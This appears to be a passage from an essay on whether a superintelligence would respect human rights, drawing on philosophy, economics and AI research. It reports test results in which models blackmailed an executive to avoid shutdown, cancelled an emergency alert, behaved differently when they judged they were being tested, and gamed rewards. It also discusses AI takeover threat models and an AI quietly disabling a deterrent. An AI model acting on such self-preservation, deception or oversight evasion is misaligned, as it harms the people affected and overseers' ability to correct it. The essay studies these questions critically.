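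The danger exists even without a God. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if the moral truth were hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that pleasure is all that matters. A superintelligence would then have strong moral reasons to turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very inefficient by that measure, so it would replace them, and would be right to do so. People would meet the same end as the townspeople fed to Nozick's monster on utilitarian grounds.

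Müller and Cannon say there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they do not defend the idea and add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. They think that if the idea were true, nobody should call extinction a "risk". That is hard to accept, because someone who learned that justice required his execution would still have something to fear.

So the four premises do not all support the same conclusion. The more freely a superintelligence follows moral truth, the more people's safety depends on what that truth is. Kant's version protects people best, because a rule that protects every rational being covers most humans. But the arguments for utilitarianism are not obviously worse than the arguments for Kant's view, and a superintelligence would not choose between them based on which was kinder to us.

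Häggström credits another possibility to the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. There might be a few stable goals, rather than an unlimited number or a single one that every superintelligence ends up with, and a machine's starting point would determine which it reached. Developers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, but their early choices would matter a great deal.

### How current models rank lives

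Researchers can already check whether AI systems tend to value people equally. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave language models many choices between two outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or some number from another. They then looked for the set of values that best explained all the choices, and used it to calculate how many lives from one group a model would trade for one life from another.

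In its choices, OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life roughly as much as ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models made more internally consistent choices than smaller ones. If these results are reliable, they slightly support Gibbard over Korsgaard, because the models became more coherent without coming to value everyone equally.

The reliability of these exchange rates is open to dispute. A model that must pick one of two outcomes has no option to rate the lives equally, so a slight tendency to favour one country may look like a firm exchange rate. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to survey questions about values shifted when researchers presented the questions slightly differently. GPT-4o's choices were also hypothetical, so they show how it completes a certain kind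 of questionnaire, not necessarily how it would act if lives were at stake.

Language models may follow something like the graded view, on which moral status rises with capacity. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between saving humans and saving animals. The models chose one human over several animals more often than people did. But when the human and the animal had equal mental capacities, the models showed no preference for the human, and when the animal was more capable, they tended to save the animal. The researchers tentatively suggest that the models were ranking lives by cognitive capacity rather than species.

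A superintelligence that kept such a ranking would put itself above all of us. But the models may only have been repeating an opinion common in the philosophy they were trained on, and a machine that could examine the opinion for itself might drop it.

### How models behave when people are in the way

A model's answers about the value of human life do not establish how it will treat people. In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested sixteen models from several developers by giving each one control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent.

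In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert that would have saved him. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs, though nobody had instructed them to harm him. He was an obstacle, as engineers who could switch off a superintelligence would be, and the models treated him much as instrumental convergence predicts.

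Anthropic designed these scenarios to leave few good options, and said that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Some models may also have detected that nobody was in danger. When Claude Opus 4 wrote that the situation seemed real, it used blackmail 55 per cent of the time, compared with under 7 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. That difference makes the result more worrying, because it suggests that a model may behave better when it detects signs that someone is watching. These models are more than a year old, and their successors may behave differently.

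Dung draws his evidence from how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system gets a numerical reward for certain results and learns to collect as much as possible. Developers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become excellent at earning it. Some game-playing systems have learned to go round in circles for ever, picking up points without playing the game as intended. Becoming more skilful did not lead them to recognise that this was pointless.

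This gives some support to the orthogonality thesis, at least for systems trained this way. But playing a video game is a fairly simple task. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks under any reward, or whether such broad ability would restrict the goals it could have.

None of these experiments can test the hopeful argument directly, because it concerns an agent that understands morality better than any human, and no current model clearly does. A believer in moral convergence can say that GPT-4o was not intelligent enough. The results do count against a weaker hope, that a system trained on most of what people have written about right and wrong will already treat them well. Claude Opus 4 could have explained why blackmail is wrong, but it still resorted to blackmail in testing.

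## When it pays the stronger party to leave the weaker its rights

An AI that saw no moral reason to respect people might still benefit from respecting them. Hume and Gauthier thought the strong gain nothing by giving rights to those with nothing to offer. But economists have argued for two centuries that people have something to offer even to a party that does everything better.

### Trade between unequals

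The argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. David Ricardo made it famous in 1817 with an example about English cloth and Portuguese wine.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can either produce 100 engineering designs or repair 20 servers, while a technician can produce 1 design or repair 2 servers. The machine is better at both jobs. But in the time each needs to repair one server, the machine could produce 5 designs and the technician only half of one. They agree to trade 2 designs for each repair. In an hour the technician repairs 2 servers and receives 4 designs, when on her own she would have produced 1. The machine gives her 4 designs and saves enough time to produce 10.

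If the machine became ten times better at design, it would give up 50 designs for each repair it did itself, so it would have even more reason to hire her.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies the principle to an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. There are infinitely many primes, so it never runs out of work, and any computing power it spends steering a repair robot can't be used to find primes. It might therefore prefer to have people maintain its servers in exchange for something like the formula for a vaccine.

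An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or electricity than of time. If chips are scarce, the AI can employ people without using up many, because people don't need advanced chips to live. But if energy is scarce, feeding a technician uses up what the AI needs most. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

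### Why the theorem takes ownership for granted

Suppose a farmer produces 10 units of goods a day, and her land and energy would yield 1,000 units a day if a machine used them. If the machine has to respect her ownership, it can rent the farm for 100 units a day. Her income is then ten times what it was, and the machine still makes 900 units a day.

If the machine can take the farm, it gets all 1,000 units a day and pays no rent. Even if she had been giving it all 10 units she produced each day, it would be 990 units a day better off without her.

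Ricardo's theorem compares trading with not trading, rather than with robbery, and assumes that each side keeps its land and freedom if they fail to agree. Anyone who uses it to argue that a superintelligence would respect people's property is therefore assuming from the start that it would.

Comparative advantage guarantees the weaker party little on its own, as the decline of working horses shows. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses presumably still had a comparative advantage at something after tractors arrived, but they owned no pasture, and their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

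People who own nothing but their labour could be in similar trouble even if the machine never stole anything. Suppose a tenth of the farm would feed one labourer. The machine would pay 100 units a day for that land, and she could earn at most 10. She couldn't afford to eat, even though trade would leave her better off than no trade.

For those who do own land, much depends on whether the stronger party finds it cheaper to buy that land or to take it. Economists have studied this choice in a case where the weaker party lost most of a continent.

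### Treaties and battles on the American frontier

In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) modelled relations between white settlers and American Indians as a choice between fighting over land and bargaining for it. Fighting destroys lives and property, so both sides would normally do better to agree to the likely result of a fight without fighting. Whether they bargain depends on how much they would lose by fighting compared with bargaining.

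Suppose a valley is worth 100 to a group of settlers. If they fight for it themselves, they have a 70 per cent chance of winning and the fighting costs them 30. A raid is therefore worth 40 to them, and they would rather buy the valley at any price below 60. Now suppose the government sends an army. Their chance of winning rises to 95 per cent and their own costs fall to 5, because taxpayers bear the rest. A raid is now worth 90, so they would pay at most 10 for the valley. If negotiating would cost them 15 in surveys, interpreters and delay, they won't negotiate.

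The record broadly fits. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, which quotes a summary by the journalist John Tierney, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles soared and treaties ceased. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a short account of the paper, dates the end of the mostly peaceful period slightly earlier, to about 1830.

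Tierney links the change to the standing army that the government established during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted Indian land usually had to fight for it themselves, with whatever help a local militia could give. Afterwards they could lobby Washington to send the army, and some officers wanted to fight because it could win them promotion. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* dates the decisive change to the army that remained after the Civil War. The two dates are compatible if the army mattered more as it grew.

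Clear property rights made it easier to buy land from Native American tribes. Most eastern tribes farmed, and their neighbours recognised their boundaries, so a buyer knew whom to pay and what he was getting. Plains tribes followed the bison across land that other tribes also used, which made their claims harder to sell or defend.

The Acadians, French settlers around the Bay of Fundy, lived in unusual peace with their Mi'kmaw neighbours for more than a century, until the British deported most of the Acadians in 1755. They farmed mainly salt marshes that they had drained, so they took little land that the Mi'kmaq depended on. The AI that Salib and Goldstein describe, which needs chips and not food, would be in a similar position.

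Counting treaties as trades makes the early period look better than it was. In 1835 a small faction of Cherokees signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up the nation's land in the Southeast. The Cherokee government rejected it, and thousands of people died when the army enforced it anyway. This still counts as one treaty and no battles. The end of the series is misleading too, because Congress stopped making treaties with tribes in 1871, partly because of a quarrel between its two houses, but it continued to reach agreements with them by statute.

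Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the US government used its superior military strength to pay less for Indian land. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) argues that settlers used coercion before land exchanges to undermine consent. So a stronger party that prefers treaties to battles may still take nearly everything, because what it offers depends on what it could get by fighting.

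People bargaining with a superintelligence would have the same problem, and its robots might make force easier for it to use than any army did for the settlers. Anderson and McChesney's model explains when the stronger party will pay rather than use force, but it doesn't show that the price was fair.

### Rights for AI systems as a way to keep the peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider an earlier stage, when people still run the courts and own all the computers. They propose giving AI systems rights while people are still strong enough to withhold them, so that the AIs have something to lose by attacking.

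Current law treats an AI as its owner's property. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner has good reason to delete or retrain it, and the police would help. An AI that could plan would foresee this and have reason to strike first, since most goals are easier to achieve if one survives. Salib and Goldstein express the resulting conflict in a table of payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters:

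| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Like the two neighbours tempted to raid each other's crops, people and the AI each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and each gets a payoff of 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening to punish the AI would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

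Salib and Goldstein show that giving the AI only a right not to be deleted, while still making it work for its owner, succeeds only for some payoffs. The AI will submit only if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and the humans will go on using it only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. If a one-sided attack wins 5,000, they can divide that amount in a way that satisfies both, but 3,999 would be too little because the two shares must total more than 4,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, because every unit it receives reduces its owner's share.

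Contracts are different because they create something to share. Without courts, a buyer and a seller face the same dilemma on a small scale. If both keep their word, each gets 3 units, but if only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each expects the other to cheat, so they don't trade, and each gets 1. If the cheated party can sue, the cheater gets only 2, and both do better by keeping their word.

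People and AIs could not use a contract to rule out war, because if the AI won there might be no court left to hear the case. But they could enforce small contracts, such as one to exchange an hour of computing for a drug design. If each exchange gives both sides 3 units, then after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001, more than a successful attack would have brought. For this to work, the AI also needs the right to own what it earns and to sue those who damage it.

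The argument has two serious weaknesses when applied to a superintelligence. The first is that the total of 5,001 counts a unit in the distant future as worth as much as a unit today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000 units. The total can reach 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 per cent per exchange. An AI that expected human labour to become useless soon would apply a much higher discount.

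The second weakness is the assumption that an attack brings a gain only once, while trade keeps bringing gains. An AI that took the farmer's land would get 1,000 units from it every day. Over time these gains add up just as those from trade do, so patience helps the farmer only if a day of trade is worth more to the AI than a day of owning her land.

Even in the improved game, peace depends on trust. If either side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting AIs rights would help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

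### Why the bargain gets worse as the gap in power grows

Salib and Goldstein's second reason for peace is that war destroys resources. Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40 per cent on average from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave them more than 40 per cent each.

Now suppose that the AI would win 99 times out of 100 and the war would destroy only 1 per cent of everything. The AI could expect to end up with about 98 per cent from fighting, and people with about 1 per cent. Both would still prefer some agreements to war, but all of those agreements leave people with less than 2 per cent. The AI would have no reason to offer more, as Wood's study of land prices suggests.

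The incentive disappears if the stronger party is powerful enough. Salib and Goldstein distinguish weak systems that people can easily control, systems of moderate power, and systems that could reliably overpower humanity. Against the strongest, they write, "We are dead either way," and giving AIs legal rights changes the outcome only for systems of moderate power.

They think an AI would have to be very powerful before it had no use for people. It would need to win with almost no losses, before anyone could burn the crops or smash the chip factories, and have no work worth contracting out to people. A superintelligence might not meet those conditions. It might also solve its energy shortage, say by inventing a practical fusion reactor, and then have less reason to compete with people for energy.

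But their proposal could help an AI become that strong, because property would let it buy computers and influence. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving their own abilities without human oversight, and set penalties far greater than the immediate harm. People could also maintain a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked. This would give an AI that still needed more chips a reason not to attack, but also a strong reason to disable the system quietly.

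In this plan, people grant the AI rights while they are stronger and hope to benefit later, when they are weaker. This is reasonable to try, since the alternative may be a fight. But nothing in the game obliges the AI to keep the rules once they no longer benefit it, and its incentive to break them would be greatest when people were least able to respond.

### Whether states would still need their people

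People already depend on stronger parties. A government can overpower any one of its citizens, but it can't overpower all of them at once without help, because it needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising against Nicolae Ceaușescu, and his rule ended within days.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that a state's dependence on its people for taxes, work, police and soldiers is a large part of what keeps it responsive to them, along with elections and courts. If AI did the work, a government could tax the companies that owned it and would lose little if its citizens went on strike. If AI also staffed the police and the army, no human would be in a position to refuse an order to shoot.

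This could happen without any AI plotting against anyone. Each ministry and company would replace people because machines were cheaper, and one that held back would fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and his co-authors add that losses in one area would make losses elsewhere harder to resist. For example, people with no economic power would have more trouble getting laws passed to protect them.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), comparing AI to oil. A ruler who relies on oil revenue has less need for educated, prosperous taxpayers, and so less reason to build schools or listen to complaints. They fear that governments and companies that relied on AI for revenue would have the same incentives. The remedies they want in place before people lose their bargaining power include AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, wide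 ownership of the technology, and stronger democratic institutions.

The evidence from oil is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tended to go with less democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, found in 2011 that it did not generally cause dictatorship. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Its institutions may have been enough to protect its people. But Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything except the oil money, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that didn't need them at all.

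A different objection is that democracies already look after many people they don't need. Most pensioners don't work or fight, yet governments that cut their pensions tend to regret it. Pensioners have votes, though, and an election removes a government only if officials and soldiers accept the result. Kulveit and his co-authors can reply that AI would replace those officials and soldiers.

History also suggests that being needed is not enough to give people rights. Landlords in eastern Europe badly needed workers in the sixteenth century and turned many of them into serfs. The economist Evsey Domar suggested in 1970 that the shortage was part of the reason, because when land is plentiful and workers are scarce, free workers can demand high pay, so landlords gain more by forcing them to stay. Slaveholders also needed the labour of the people they enslaved. Usefulness protected people's lives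 to some extent, but it protected their freedom only when they could leave, strike or fight back.

This also counts against comparative advantage as a defence of human rights. A superintelligence that valued people as technicians might want to keep them alive and working without wanting to pay them.

People could try to replace wages with ownership, so that everyone had a share in the machines. Alaska does something similar with oil, paying each eligible resident a yearly dividend from a state fund. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans could at least vote against him, but a state or a superintelligence that no longer needed the people it paid could stop the dividend whenever it chose.

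### What it would cost to spare the Earth

People with nothing to sell and no way to resist might still survive because sparing them would take few resources. A superintelligence that spread through the solar system might build a Dyson shell of solar panels around the Sun. To keep people alive, it would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

The Sun shines equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled the Earth's distance *d*, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth, with radius *r*, blocks a disc with an area of π*r*², so its share of the light is π*r*² ÷ 4π*d*², or (*r* ÷ 2*d*)². The radius is 6,371 kilometres and the distance is 149.6 million kilometres, which makes the share about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same share of a $50,000 annual income is about two thousandths of a cent.

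Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who once led work at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, thinks that an AI might care slightly about people even if it mostly wanted something else, and that this could be enough to protect them. Humans care a little about many creatures that are useless to them, and an AI that learned from human writing might too. On the forum LessWrong, he has considered an AI that gives the wishes of weaker beings a weight of one part in a trillion. If the AI had only one star, that weight would be too small to justify leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. But if it collected the output of more than about 450 stars like the Sun, the light reaching the Earth would be less than a trillionth of its energy supply.

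Christiano doesn't find this very reassuring. In his 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11 per cent. He evidently thinks a takeover would have about an even chance of leaving most people alive.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* is Yudkowsky's reply to people who want AI to advance quickly and say that the solar system has room for everyone. He compares the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth to the same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, which is $77.18. Arnault won't send you $77.18 just because he can easily afford it. Likewise, a superintelligence that could easily spare Earth's sunlight would have no reason to do so unless it wanted something that would result.

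The comparison is good but doesn't settle the matter. Arnault couldn't give $77.18 to everyone on Earth, because that would cost over $600 billion, whereas an AI would have only one humanity to spare. He also gives money to things he cares about, and his family and company pledged €200 million towards rebuilding Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire. Christiano could say that an AI would spare people even if it cared about them far less than Arnault cares about Notre-Dame.

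Yudkowsky's claim is also conditional. *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the LessWrong version of his essay, says that superintelligences will not spare us the sunlight if "they don't care about you". Christiano could agree with that conditional claim. They disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an AI is unlikely to care even slightly about people. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he argues that people's concern for strangers and other creatures came from a particular evolutionary history, and that we have no reason to expect minds with a different history to acquire it automatically. An AI could care slightly about any of countless things, such as crystals or prime numbers, and most of them have nothing to do with people.

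Soares also doubts that an AI's slight concern for roughly the right things would help us much. An AI that liked human conversation a little might get it from small simulated talkers, which would take fewer resources than eight billion people who need oceans and an atmosphere. To help us, it would have to care about the people who already exist and about what they want for themselves. Christiano's idea of respecting weaker beings' wishes describes roughly this kind of concern, but it is fairly specific to expect an AI to acquire by accident.

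Developers try to train their systems to care about people, which gives some reason to hope that such concern won't depend on accident. But a stronger motive can easily override slight concern, as may have happened when some models in an Anthropic test cancelled a trapped executive's emergency alert.

An AI that left the Earth to people would give up matter it could build with, as well as sunlight. The Earth contains about one part in 450 of the mass of all the planets, a share about five million times larger than its share of the Sun's light. Its share of the planets' rock and metal is larger still, because most of the remaining mass is hydrogen and helium in Jupiter and Saturn. People might also build a second superintelligence to compete with the AI, so it would have to guard or disarm them.

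An AI that starts on Earth has all its factories here, and it might expand more slowly if it avoided poisoning the air or overheating the planet. A patient AI would lose little from the delay. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of what we could ever affect out of reach each year. Over ten years, that would be about two parts in a billion. An AI in a hurry, perhaps because it had a rival, would give a ten-year delay much more weight, and it would have to choose while it still shared a planet with us.

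## Whether being well kept would be enough

A superintelligence that spared the Earth might also be fond of its people, and feed, house and protect them better than any government has. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that if we were lucky, the machines might "decide to keep us as pets". Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, sounded keener in 2015, when he said that we want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time.

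Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, explains why it matters whether being well kept would be enough. People board planes although a few crash, because a flight normally ends with a safe arrival. Nobody would board if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived. Similarly, if the best that people can expect from a superintelligence is a bad life as a pet, they have reason not to build one, however unlikely anything worse is.

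The Troogs' pets lived in cages and died young. A kinder owner could fix both problems, but the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that people would still be unfree.

### Freedom as having no master

Sparrow relies on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who revived an old republican idea of freedom. (It has nothing to do with the American party.) On a more familiar view, a person is free as long as nobody interferes with her. On Pettit's view, she is unfree if somebody could interfere with her at will, even if nobody does. Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that three conditions are met:

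1. It has the capacity to interfere with the other.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference affects certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

Suppose a superintelligence lets a woman live in whatever town she likes. It could move her tomorrow, nobody could make it answer to her, and where to live is a choice she would otherwise make for herself. It therefore dominates her, even if it never moves her. Pettit compares people in her position to a horse whose rider lets it wander. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes another of his images, in which freedom requires both open doors and "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without difficulty or penalty.

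The hardest word in the definition is "arbitrary". In 1997 Pettit called interference arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests and opinions of the people it affects. He later preferred to speak of uncontrolled interference, meaning interference that the person affected does not control. A tax inspector interferes with people, but they have some control over him through courts and elections. A reliably kind machine might pass the first test if something forced it to serve our interests as we see them, but it would fail the second unless we controlled it.

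Pettit also offers a rough test for domination, which he calls the eyeball test. Free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, even if some are much richer than others. An employee who laughs at all her boss's jokes because he could sack her on a whim fails the test, even if he has no plans to. Sparrow thinks people would fail it with a superintelligence, because they would have a strong incentive to please it, much as pets try to please their owners.

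The risk is part of what is wrong with this position. If a keeper had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing interest in people, the chance of that happening within 69 years would be about 50 per cent. But Pettit's complaint would hold even if the risk were zero, since the woman would still live in her house only because the machine let her.

### Sparrow's answers to three replies

Sparrow argues that a friendly superintelligence would still be a dictator, even if it interfered only when that was in our interests. Suppose it confiscates a man's cigarettes. It may be right that he will live longer without them, but it has replaced his judgement of his interests with its own, and he can't do anything about it. This is close to the arrangement Hume describes, in which the weak get humane treatment but no justice.

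A better keeper would ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow agrees that this would be an improvement, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". Rulers must give reasons that citizens can accept, and citizens must be able to stop rulers whose reasons don't convince them, as a last resort by overthrowing the government. A superintelligence could hold a referendum every week and obey every result, but people would have no way to force it to keep doing so.

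People kept by a superintelligence might not even know when to object. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) points out that the kind of control Pettit describes requires people to be able to tell when interference is arbitrary. If a machine diverted a river for reasons that took a million pages to explain, the farmers downstream could not judge whether it had treated them fairly. Rost applies six tests of good government to a superintelligence with limited authority and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. Better institutions might fix two of these failures, for instance by keeping the machine's authority narrow. The other two are that citizens could not follow the machine's reasons and could not escape domination. Rost thinks these require new political theory.

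Rost also argues that the usual safeguards would weaken together. In an ordinary state, a court may catch what parliament misses. But if judges, legislators and engineers all fail to understand what a machine is doing, none of them can make up for the others.

The third reply is that developers could build a superintelligence that would never want to harm us. Sparrow's first answer is that it could still harm us if it did want to, so we would depend on its wishes. To preserve our freedom, its design would have to make such a wish impossible, and he wonders whether a machine so limited would be an agent at all. Luck replies that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet we still consider them agents. This seems right. Sparrow is more convincing when he doubts that we could permanently limit something cleverer than we are. If we succeeded, any mistake in the machine's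 idea of our interests might be permanent too.

Republicans usually deny that a man's neighbours dominate him merely because they could join forces and take his house, since the neighbours are not a single agent with a will of its own. If they did dominate him, Sparrow's standard might look impossible to meet even among humans. The neighbours would first have to find one another, agree on a plan and trust each other to carry it out, and some would probably warn him, whereas a superintelligence could act without recruiting anyone.

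### Luck's comparison with God

Luck restates Sparrow's argument in numbered steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want to have no master.
3. Anyone who should want to have no master should hope that nobody builds a friendly superintelligence.
4. So we should hope that nobody builds one.

The third premise depends on two further claims. The first is that wanting no master means wanting there to be nothing that can interfere arbitrarily in our choices, and the second is that a friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way.

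Luck then replaces the machine with God, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, meaning free of irrational influences. On Swinburne's account, such a being always knows the best action and nothing stops him from doing it, so he is perfectly good.

None of Sparrow's answers depends on the keeper being a machine. A perfectly good God would act for the best, as an ideal benevolent dictator would. God might consult us, but we could never overthrow him or meet him as equals. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God, not even one who never intervenes. Luck thinks this will trouble people who would like God to exist, whether or not they believe he does.

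It won't trouble everyone. Thomas Nagel, for example, has written that he hopes there is no God. Believers could also reply that God is good by definition in Luck's example, while we could only guess that a real machine was good. That is an excellent reason to fear building a superintelligence more than we fear God. But it concerns the risk that the machine will turn out badly, and Sparrow's argument was supposed to work even if the machine turns out well.

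Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us and that we would lose freedom as a result, but he denies that this loss must be bad. He imagines that humanity uses a superintelligence to transform itself, grows decadent, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one version, the machine can never act against human interests, and humans destroy or dominate all sentient life. In the other, the machine can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the machine dominates the humans in it.

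He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", or as free as possible while something can still stop us when it is right to do so. A good superintelligence would not interfere constantly. It would stop a parent who burned a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolded a child a little too harshly, because the parent's freedom to bring up a child matters more than preventing a small injustice.

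The dispute therefore depends on how much weight the first premise gives to freedom. If it means only that freedom is one good thing among others, the argument shows that a friendly superintelligence would have a serious drawback, which a cure for most diseases might outweigh. Sparrow's conclusion follows only if freedom matters so much that nothing the machine offered could make up for losing it. It is hard to believe that this is true in every case, because most people who were about to die of hunger would accept a master who fed them.

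But Luck's story shows only that someone should be able to stop people who are about to commit an atrocity. His argument also needs it to show that whoever stops them should answer to no one, and it doesn't. A police force can stop a murderer while still being subject to courts and voters. Luck could reply that all of humanity has become corrupt in his story, so no check that humans controlled would work. That is a fair point about a very unusual emergency. But a machine strong enough to stop a war fleet could also decide where everyone lived, and we would have to trust it to do only the first.

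Luck is not very confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of master. He claims only that if it were, our loss of freedom would not be a good enough reason to wish it did not exist.

### People bred to be content

A keeper could avoid complaints by changing the people it keeps. Nozick left open whether it would be all right to breed contented natural slaves, and whether people had already done something similar by domesticating animals. The phrase "natural slave" goes back to Aristotle, who wrongly thought that nature had suited some people for slavery. A superintelligence might be able to make people who are suited for it.

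Suppose a superintelligence breeds people who love sorting its spare parts and never wish to do anything else. They are healthy and happy, so a utilitarian who looked only at their lives would find little to object to. They also pass the eyeball test, because they feel no fear and don't want to flatter anyone. But Sparrow says the test assumes that people accurately understand their relationships with others, and the superintelligence has made sure that these people don't.

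Pettit's three conditions work better because none of them depends on how anyone feels. The keeper can still separate a sorter from her children or stop feeding her, and she has no say in either decision.

Even this definition has a gap, because it covers only interference in choices that a person is in a position to make. If the keeper bred people who could not form a plan of their own, it would have fewer choices to interfere with, and under the definition it would dominate them less. That would be a strange result, since a master who bred more limited slaves would not seem to be any less their master.

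It is hard to say whom the breeding itself wrongs, although it is natural to object to it. The sorters would not otherwise exist, and they are glad that they do. Nozick's reply about the child whom parents raise to be killed depends on the child having a claim that the parents violate. If rights protect a person's ability to shape a life according to some overall conception, as Nozick thinks, sorters who still have that ability could claim the chance to use it, while those without it would have a weaker claim, at least on his account.

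The wrong is much clearer when the keeper alters people who already exist. If a woman wants to be a doctor and the keeper rewires her brain so that she wants to sort spare parts instead, it has destroyed her plans without her consent. Her later contentment doesn't undo the wrong, just as a thief doesn't undo a theft by making the victim forget he owned the painting.

Something similar could happen without any such plan. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the fear that powerful AI will leave people passive, as parents can spoil a child by doing everything for them. After three generations without running a hospital or settling a dispute, people might no longer know how, and might not mind. The paper holds that caring ethically also means respecting autonomy and avoiding domination, so a keeper that let people become helpless would be caring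 for them badly.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, hopes that a far more capable AI would be a very kind keeper. According to Egan in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that tech companies could not keep AI submissive once it was much smarter than people. The only model he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby", so he argued that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts.

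He explained the idea at greater length to Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. Evolution has strongly shaped mothers to respond to their babies. A mother can't bear the sound of crying, she gets hormonal rewards for being kind, and she genuinely cares. A superintelligence with similar instincts could remove them by rewriting its own code, but it would not want to, just as most mothers would refuse to switch theirs off, because the baby would suffer.

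Hinton told Zhao that an AI much smarter than us would be able to take over if it wanted to, so we have to make it not want to. He thinks this is the best we can hope for, and said in Las Vegas, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Sparrow agrees that our safety would depend on what the AI wanted, but takes that dependence as proof that we would be unfree.

A baby has a great deal of influence over its mother but no control in Pettit's sense. Hinton pointed out at the Starmus science festival in October 2026 that a baby's crying can determine what its mother does, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026). But the mother decides whether the crying means hunger or tiredness, and the baby can't appeal if she gets it wrong.

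Other adults also hold real mothers to account. Hinton mentions the social pressure on mothers to look after their babies, and a court can take a child away from a mother who doesn't. He told Zhao that other AI mothers would similarly have to restrain one that went wrong. That might keep people alive, but they would have no say in what counted as going wrong.

The parent-child relationship is still the best example of justified domination. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it all would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Parents should keep this power as small as they can. Luck notes that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he uses the case only to show that domination is sometimes permissible.

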